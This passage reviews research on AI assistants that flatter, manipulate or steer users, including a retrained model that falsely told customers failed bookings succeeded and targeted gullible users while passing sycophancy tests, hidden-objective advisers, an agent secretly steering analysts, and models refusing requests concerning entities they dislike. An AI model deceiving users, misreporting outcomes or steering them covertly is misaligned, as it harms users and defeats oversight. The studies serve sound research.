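In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training on approval produces this kind of behaviour. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use when users wanted encouragement, and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, it told customers their booking had gone through, because customers tended to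 give low ratings when it mentioned an error.

In an experiment that closely resembles the budgeting example, researchers trained a chatbot on therapy-style conversations with simulated users. As few as 2% of these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest were independent-minded. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible or over-dependent users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training.

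Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began steering customers away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers demonstrated what can happen in settings they chose because they expected trouble. The users were simulated, and their descriptions usually made the gullible ones easy to spot, although the assistant still targeted them when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects when real people rated answers in lower-stakes tasks.

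Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

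OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not mention memory, and it proposed more personalisation as part of the solution, including a choice of personalities. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse "in some cases", but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

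Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. Such a trial is a poor safeguard. In the budgeting example, selective flattery raises average approval from 69% to 72.5%, so it would look like an improvement in a trial that measured approval.

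The incident supports part of what Williams and colleagues found, since user approval probably helped make a widely used assistant more sycophantic. It provides little evidence about targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and, apart from the remark about memory, did not say whether some users got more flattery than others.

OpenAI first responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer view can also give a system more reason to change its users, because it has more time to make up for the initial loss. Converting Bob became worthwhile only at the third step, and Alice was perfectly satisfied in the long run.

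### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

The best evidence on memory comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking it 90 questions each on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the person asking in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

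The models answered each dilemma with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile summarising that history. The last two columns show how many percentage points each kind of background added to the share of sycophantic replies.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
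| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A memory profile contains less information than the history it summarises, but it increased sycophancy much more in three of the models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompt was responsible, rather than the amount of information about the user. They supplied the profiles with an instruction to personalise the reply, and a model might respond to that instruction by being nicer to everyone. The study did not test this by giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile.

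Two other results suggest that knowledge of the user was not the main cause. Models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more sycophantic. Three models also became more sycophantic after the researchers gave them conversations that contained nothing about the student and were mostly about factual questions and writing tasks. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

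Knowledge of the user's politics did matter when models explained political topics. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten issues, such as immigration and taxes, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's history made no reliable difference overall. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. An assistant might do this by choosing a policy the user already likes, without praising the user or endorsing any opinion.

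These numbers are rough because there were so few students, all from US colleges. The researchers also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies do not let outsiders test the ones in their products. Still, the large differences between models fit OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. They also suggest that developers can avoid the problem, since neither kind of background significantly affected GPT-5.1, the newest model tested.

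### What flattery does to people

When people ask who was right in an argument, a flattering answer can affect how they treat the other person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models give such answers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the person asking in 51% of 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole had blamed that person.

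Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The AI endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. People whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

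The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects, with differences of 1.5 to 2 points in how right people felt and 1 to 1.5 points in their willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. The difference may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

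A warmer, more human tone made no difference to these judgments. People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A developer who trains an assistant on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

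The experiments had no neutral adviser, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. People who are told they behaved badly may become more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also could not know who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. This is less of a concern for the imagined conflicts, because the forum had already judged the person in the wrong. The researchers used no information about the participants when deciding who received flattery, so the results do not show whether personalising flattery makes it more effective.

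Sycophancy can affect political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while chatbots that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

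Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts, which usually occur together in sycophantic replies. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided selection of facts was what made views more extreme and certain. This agrees with the persuasion experiments, in which models that made more factual claims changed more minds. A developer could therefore remove every compliment from an assistant's replies and leave most of its effect on political beliefs intact.

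### How empty agreement adds up

Agreement can mislead even a careful person who reasons correctly from it. Suppose the Denver user is 60% sure that a weekend catering business would pay for itself within a year. She describes the plan to her assistant, which calls it a great idea. She assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to say this about a good plan as about a bad one. According to Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each such reply should double her odds:

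- Before she asks, her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.
- After one agreement they are 3 to 1, which is 75%.
- After two they are 6 to 1, or about 86%.
- After three they are 12 to 1, or about 92%.

But if the assistant would have praised any plan, its praise carries no information, so she should have multiplied her odds by 1 each time and stayed at 60%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example of this kind of agreement. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably get a yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

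Most assistants are presumably somewhere in between. One might praise 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Each agreement should then multiply her odds that the plan is good by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so three would raise her confidence from 60% to about 72%. Even that is too high if she asks the same question three times, because the second and third answers mostly repeat the first. An objection would be much more informative, because this assistant objects to 20% of bad plans but only 5% of good ones. A single objection should cut her odds to a quarter of what they were, and her confidence from 60% to 27%.

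United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a more formal version of this argument by Chandra and colleagues. They modelled a perfectly rational user, who always updates correctly on new evidence, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into what they call "delusional spiraling". The chatbot endorses an idea, the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, the chatbot endorses that too, and the cycle repeats. The mathematical model doesn't establish how often such spirals happen, but it does show that a person need not be gullible or unwell to be at risk.

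The experiments suggest that people overestimate the value of a chatbot's agreement. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Participants may have been right about the challenging chatbots, since one that objects to everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything, but they were wrong to trust the sycophantic ones. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw it as more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery.

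### Do users want an assistant that agrees with them?

In both sets of experiments, people preferred the sycophantic AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. For each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask.

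One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Someone who cares more about other people than about achievement would see these replies:

| What the adviser shares with the participant | Its advice | How often participants chose it, across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
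| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view when it rests on their own values. If so, an assistant could use what it knows about a person to disagree with them more helpfully. But the study's design makes the result look stronger than it is. Two advisers recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and only one recommended the other, so people who leaned towards the first option could split their choices between two advisers. Together, those two advisers got 60% of the choices.

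The participants may not have been choosing disagreement, either. The researchers inferred each person's "decision" from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who values friendship highly might still have wanted to stay at home that evening, in which case the adviser they chose agreed with them.

The study also found little evidence that shared reasons mattered by themselves. When two advisers recommended the same decision, participants chose the one with matching reasons only about two percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing whether shared values make disagreement more welcome would have required an adviser who shared neither the participant's decision nor their reasons. When participants later chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message, they no longer preferred the one who shared only their reasons.

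Even so, people seem less attached to agreement in this study than in the others, possibly because they had nothing to defend. The dilemmas here were hypothetical and still undecided, whereas participants in the other experiments were discussing political beliefs they already held or, in many cases, their own behaviour in a real argument. If that explanation is right, the Denver user might welcome objections to her catering business while she is still thinking about it, but give them a thumbs-down once she has paid for the equipment.

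## Do people notice when an assistant steers them?

A sycophantic assistant moves people towards what they already wanted to hear. An assistant can also move them towards what someone else wants, perhaps because the company that runs it put an instruction in the system prompt or because an advertiser paid. The model may also favour some options without being told to.

Suppose the Denver user asks where to keep her savings, and the assistant has hidden instructions to favour a particular bank. She might not notice the favouritism, or she might notice it, open the account, and sincerely believe that the interest rate decided her choice. Few experiments on steering directly measure whether people notice the favouritism or whether they recognise its effect on their choice. Most ask people whether the assistant was helpful or why they chose as they did, and it is easy to read too much into the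 answers.

Steering is also harder for her to notice than for the researchers, who can compare people whose assistants favoured different options. She sees only one conversation, and a good argument for the bank reads the same whether or not someone told the assistant to make it.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people take advice from GPT-4o. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision came with a description of an imaginary user's needs and four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The bad purchases resembled familiar traps, such as a suspiciously cheap product available only by pre-order.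 The bad ways of coping included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

Each participant had one of three advisers. The neutral one was meant to help the user. The second had secret instructions to promote one of the worse options. Its prompt set a score of 100 points if the user ended up with that option, 50 for another bad one and 0 for the best. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

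*PNAS* published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in that version, the two advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. If 10% of people would have preferred it anyway, that would raise the share to between 36% and 47%. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

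Most participants still called these advisers helpful. The earlier version of the paper also reports how many mentioned, unprompted, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

| Adviser | Called it helpful (purchases) | Called it helpful (emotional problems) | Mentioned a possible motive (purchases) | Mentioned a possible motive (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
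| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

More than a quarter of the shoppers whose adviser used manipulation tactics voiced suspicion without being asked, and more may well have noticed something. The tactics seem to be a poor choice for a manipulator, since they did not reliably increase the adviser's influence. When the advice was about emotional problems, the differences in suspicion were small enough to be due to chance.

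A shopper can also find an assistant helpful without thinking it is unbiased, for example because a pushy assistant explained what a heart-rate sensor does. The ratings show that a company could not rely on a satisfaction survey to find this kind of steering, but they don't show that nearly nine people in ten were fooled.

All three advisers, including the neutral one, were personalised with the participant's results on a ten-question personality test. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the hidden objective, but does not show whether the personality results made the steering more effective or harder to spot. Participants were also shopping for a fictional person and lost nothing by choosing badly, so they may have been more willing than usual to trust the adviser.

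Google DeepMind found similar results on tactics in much larger experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for a side that the researchers had secretly assigned. For one group, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

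In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. The two versions of the AI usually had much the same effect on what people believed and did. People tended to change their minds less when the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged other people or groups. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone.

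The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where both versions changed more minds and persuaded more people to stake a real bonus on their investment strategy. It was smallest in health, where the version without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Results from India mostly differed from those in the UK and US, so none of these effects should be assumed to hold everywhere.

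Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed the steering. Gemini had no personal profiles to use in these experiments, and the paper leaves highly personalised manipulation to future work. Together, the two studies suggest that a user watching for guilt trips and false deadlines would catch clumsy steering. An adviser that politely makes the best case for its assigned option shows far fewer signs of steering and seems about as effective.

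To find out whether personalisation hides steering, researchers would have to give an adviser the same hidden objective with and without a user profile, then ask people what they had noticed. An argument built around the Denver user's own rent might feel like her own idea, or it might put her on guard. Participants in the stock-ranking experiment did recognise that the AI had fitted its arguments to them.

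### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Experts might be expected to notice steering more often than online participants with an imaginary shopping list. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. The experiment was designed to test the assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts still make the decisions that matter even when an agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

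The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much a subsidised advice service had raised the farms' productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. This involved four decisions that each had two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of them. The analysts could define productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between the farms that used the service and those that didn't, or compare how much each group had changed over time.

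KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which a coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour for each decision. The researchers told the agent which answer to favour in a hidden system prompt. They also told it to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time.

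Because a coin toss decided which answer the agent argued for, 50% is the right figure to compare this with, even if one answer is much more popular than the other. Suppose 90 analysts in 100 would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent said. The agent argues for yield per hectare half the time, so it would agree with about 45 of those 90 by chance, and with about five of the other ten. Analysts who ignored the agent would therefore match it about 50 times in 100, and anything reliably above that is due to the agent.

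Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody chose an answer just to defy the agent, about seven in ten decisions would have been different if the agent had favoured the other answer.

Already having an opinion did not protect people much. Analysts who had taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference. With only 50 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

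The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation. Its estimated effect there was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. But the earlier decisions had already done much to determine the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the sides the agent had taken on the four technical questions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst on guard only against being told what to recommend would have missed the agent's influence on those earlier decisions.

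Afterwards, participants mostly recalled their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

That 15% may understate how many analysts noticed the agent's influence. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give the argument for it, not the name of the colleague who suggested it, so an analyst could have been fully aware of the agent's influence and still left it out. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. The figure is a bigger problem for anyone who checks AI-assisted work by reading the reasons given for it, because in most cases those reasons would not have revealed that the agent had any part in the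 decision.

The side the agent took did not depend on who the analyst was, so this is evidence about AI influence in general, not about personalisation. Anthropic was studying its own product, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had begun. The analysts also had no real client to answer to, and someone whose name will be on the report for years might argue with the agent more.

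### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible suggestion?

Research on over-reliance usually counts how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. That measure doesn't work here, because the agent never argued for an answer that was plainly wrong. An analyst who thinks two methods are about equally good loses nothing by taking the one the agent argues for, and saves time for other things.

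The analysts were arguably better off overall with AI, even if they deferred to it a little on how to measure productivity. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The two answers could lead to different recommendations. A handful of coin tosses largely decided whether the cooperative's farmers kept their advice service, and the board would surely have wanted to know this. An analyst who had realised how much depended on the choice of measure could have run the analysis both ways and reported both results.

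Another problem arises only when many people use the same model. If ten teams studying the same question each choose independently between two equally good methods, the chance that all ten pick the same one is about 0.2%. If they all work with an agent that favours one of the methods, and each team follows it with a probability of 86%, the chance that all ten pick the agent's method is about 22%. A reader of the ten reports would naturally take the agreement as a sign that the method was the right one. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in the safety research meant to check AI systems.

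Personal decisions can be preference-sensitive, meaning that the right choice depends on what the person wants. The Denver user could use her spare money to pay off a loan early or to build up her savings, and no financial adviser would call either choice wrong. But if she hates being in debt, saving is the wrong choice for her. In decisions like this, an assistant that steers people at random will sometimes lead them to a defensible choice that doesn't suit them, and an outside observer couldn't tell from the result. Whether such influence is manipulation depends on the definition, but it can do harm either way.

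### Why people's own accounts miss the influence

People misjudged what influenced them long before AI assistants existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

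Experience seems mainly to have given the estate agents a better explanation for their judgements. An AI agent can supply a ready-made explanation, as Claude Code did when it argued for its side of each technical question. An analyst who is then asked why they made a choice already has a good answer, and may have no particular reason to wonder where it came from.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant whose suggestions the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their attitudes in a later survey shifted the same way. The shift in attitudes is more troubling than the shift in the posts, because people can accept a suggested sentence to save effort without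 believing it. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted. The assistant was hardly personalised, since it responded to what each person typed but the side it favoured did not depend on who they were.

Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people much from its influence. In investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, researchers at City St George's, University of London, found that AI advice influenced people who preferred human advice just as much. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that participants thought an adviser less competent if they knew it was an AI, but there was no evidence that they thought any worse of its recommendations. In their work on flattery, Cheng and colleagues also found a gap between how far people trusted advice and how far it influenced them. Someone's sincere survey answer that they would never let a chatbot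 decide for them therefore does little to predict whether a chatbot with a good argument will persuade them. These studies compare AI advisers with human ones, and none shows what a personalised AI would do.

The type of decision may matter. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, from 2021, compared open recommendations with covert ones. The open recommendations influenced political choices, while the covert ones influenced whom people wanted to date. The researchers guess that people welcome an algorithm's opinion on questions that look objective but would rather ask a friend about matters of taste. If that is right, hiding the influence is most effective where people would otherwise resist it. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't fit Sabour and colleagues' results especially well, since their hidden objectives worked better on purchases than on emotional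 problems.

### When the model has favourites of its own

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which side the assistant took. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave when they are not told to act on their preferences. They measured the preferences of five leading models in two ways and found them highly consistent. They then had the models advise simulated users whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences. All five models gave donation advice that followed their own preferences, and all five refused requests more often when these concerned an entity they liked less.

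The same preferences barely affected how well the models performed. On a test of factual questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. The preferences had no detectable effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents. Perhaps they affect advice more because there is no correct answer to check it against, so a model can recommend a charity it favours without making an identifiable mistake.

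Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show whether real people would notice the slant or follow it. The simulated users had their own priorities, but this is a limited form of personalisation. It's unclear how the same models would advise someone if they had a year's information about that person's values.

A lean can also come from a belief someone has given the model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned opposing beliefs to AI agents and gave them the same data and the same question, in fields from political science to biology. Nobody asked for a particular result, yet the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. After trying various analyses, they tended to settle on one that suited their assigned belief. No human users took part, but a user could find this kind of lean hard to notice, because each report could look like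 a competent analysis of real data and the user would normally see only one.

Knowing about the slant helps people only partly, according to a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. The model's AI adviser knows more than the person it advises, and its goals are to be accurate and to please them. It personalises its advice by tilting it towards what each person would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for information, and their politics distort their view of the facts. People who expect the tilt can subtract the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an adviser that didn't tilt its advice, because the tilted advice varies less with the facts. The Denver user, for example, can disregard praise that her assistant would give a bank at any interest rate, but she still won't know which bank pays the most.

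### Assistants with something to sell

Companies that run assistants have taken different positions on advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for US users on the free tier and the cheap Go plan. Labelled adverts would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI said that adverts would not influence the answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users could turn off advert personalisation. Anthropic announced the following month that it would keep adverts out of Claude. Meta had already said that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and adverts they see on its other services, excluding certain sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

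A labelled box under an answer is about the easiest form of commercial influence to notice. The promise about the answer itself matters more, but users can't check it from their own conversations, because a paid recommendation and an unpaid one can be worded identically. Checking it would take an experiment like the one Herdagdelen and colleagues ran, with sponsorship assigned at random and a large number of answers to compare.

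Targeting based on chat data can work without changing the assistant's answers. The Denver user might get sound advice about an unpaid bill in the evening and see an advert for a loan the next morning. She would notice the advert but might not connect it with the conversation, and its timing could matter more than its content.

When a provider builds its own interests into an assistant's answers, the effect can be large. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, so choosing the other was an error whatever a person's preferences. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

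Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference, so it is hard to explain the whole problem by people not noticing. They could have known about the bank's interest and still failed to use that knowledge, perhaps because the warning didn't tell them which fund the bank wanted to sell, or because the chatbot's explanation was the most convincing one they had. The reported comparisons varied the chatbot's instructions and the disclosure, but not what the chatbot knew about the investor. Many investors could encounter such advice, since 54% of the 836 UK retail investors Opinium surveyed in July had already used AI to look up investment information.

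Shopping experiments have produced similar results. The Commonplace's *Weekly Research Digest* (2026) summarises two large trials of conversational AI. One found that a conversational interface tripled the number of sponsored choices, and the other found increases in petition-signing and donations. Simple labels did not cancel the effects, and people's reported attitudes did not predict their behaviour. Some of the tripling may have little to do with persuasion. An assistant typically suggests a few products, while a page of search results shows dozens, and people are more likely to choose a sponsored product when it has fewer rivals. That effect would still be valuable to advertisers, but it would come from the format and does not show whether a user profile would add to it.

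Some assistants now also buy things for people, so a seller can influence a purchase by swaying the agent instead of the shopper. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran consumer-choice experiments on AI agents and found that the agents' decisions shifted predictably and substantially. They describe the agents as strongly biased choosers, even though they lack the mental limits that usually explain such biases in people.

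PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a direct comparison between AI models and people. Researchers adapted a game in which players look for the basket with the most valuable hidden prizes, with a small penalty for uncovering each prize. They made one option the default, suggested it or highlighted it. The models were swayed much more easily than human players had been. Online shops constantly highlight and suggest things, and most human shoppers have had years of practice at ignoring these nudges.

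A good user model might help an agent here. If the model records that the Denver user wants a winter coat that will last ten years, the agent has a reason to pass over the one with the "bestseller" badge. But if the agent picks that coat anyway, the user has no conversation in which she could have noticed anything odd. She gets the coat and perhaps a brief explanation of the choice. To find out whether the badge affected it, she would have to compare the coats herself, which is the job she had given to the agent.

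## How much judgment do people hand over in everyday use, and what follows?

Someone who sends an agent to buy a coat knows that they have handed over a decision. In ordinary conversation, whether a user hands one over can depend on how they word a question. A user who asks "Should I pay off my loan early?" is asking the assistant to choose. If she instead asks "What should I think about before paying off my loan early?", she could get much the same facts without asking it to choose.

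Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, measured how often people ask each kind of question. (Myra Cheng also led the experiments on flattery described earlier.) They say that a person uses a language model as an *oracle* when they ask it to supply an interpretation, judgment, decision or piece of personal writing. The alternative is to ask for information or help that the person can use to reach their own answer. The study covers four tasks, with example prompts for each:

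| What the person wants to do | Oracle request | Request for help thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judge right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choose what to do | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
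| Express themselves | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Can you make my email more concise" |

Oracle requests show how often people ask an assistant for a verdict, but not how often they engage in *deferral*, which means adopting its judgment in place of their own with little examination. People can ask for a verdict and still dispute it, as they sometimes do when they ask a friend whether they were in the wrong.

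### How often people ask for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Most came from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from ThoughtTrace, to which 1,058 people contributed in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts were personal questions of the four kinds in the table, even though the researchers had filtered out WildChat prompts with no personal element.

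Over 90% of prompts were oracle requests when people wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do and a little over half for personal writing. The 90% may partly reflect how people normally talk, since people rarely show a friend a text message and ask for a list of possible interpretations. The labels are also rough. Gemini agreed with each of two human annotators on just under three-quarters of a test sample, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

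The public data showed no overall rise in oracle requests. To study a longer period, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people donate an analysis of their private ChatGPT or Claude histories without sharing the conversations themselves. Fifty-two Americans donated analyses, which labelled 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's message was an oracle request rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). At that rate, if half of someone's personal questions started out as oracle requests, the share would rise to 58% after one year and 66% after two. Requests to interpret a situation grew fastest, while requests for a range of options became less common.

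However, oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.09, which could easily be chance). One reason is that people asked the assistant to write personal messages for them much less often. Excluding these writing tasks, the oracle share of all messages rose, with an odds ratio of 1.30 a year. People's total messages doubled each year and their oracle requests grew 2.27-fold, so someone who made ten such requests a month would be making about 23 a month a year later.

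These trends can't safely be generalised to the public. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified by regularly using ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and having had more than 50 conversations with an AI. Only 52 of those finished the study, and they had to be comfortable running their private chats through a stranger's software. A sample this small can't reliably show which kinds of people changed most. The study also can't separate changes in the users from changes in the models. Someone who asked for options in 2023 and for a decision in 2026 may have become more dependent, or may have noticed that the answers had improved.

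### Do people know they are doing it?

Before the donors saw their results, they ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. When one of the oracle roles was among a donor's three most frequent uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles.

Almost all participants accepted the analysis. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

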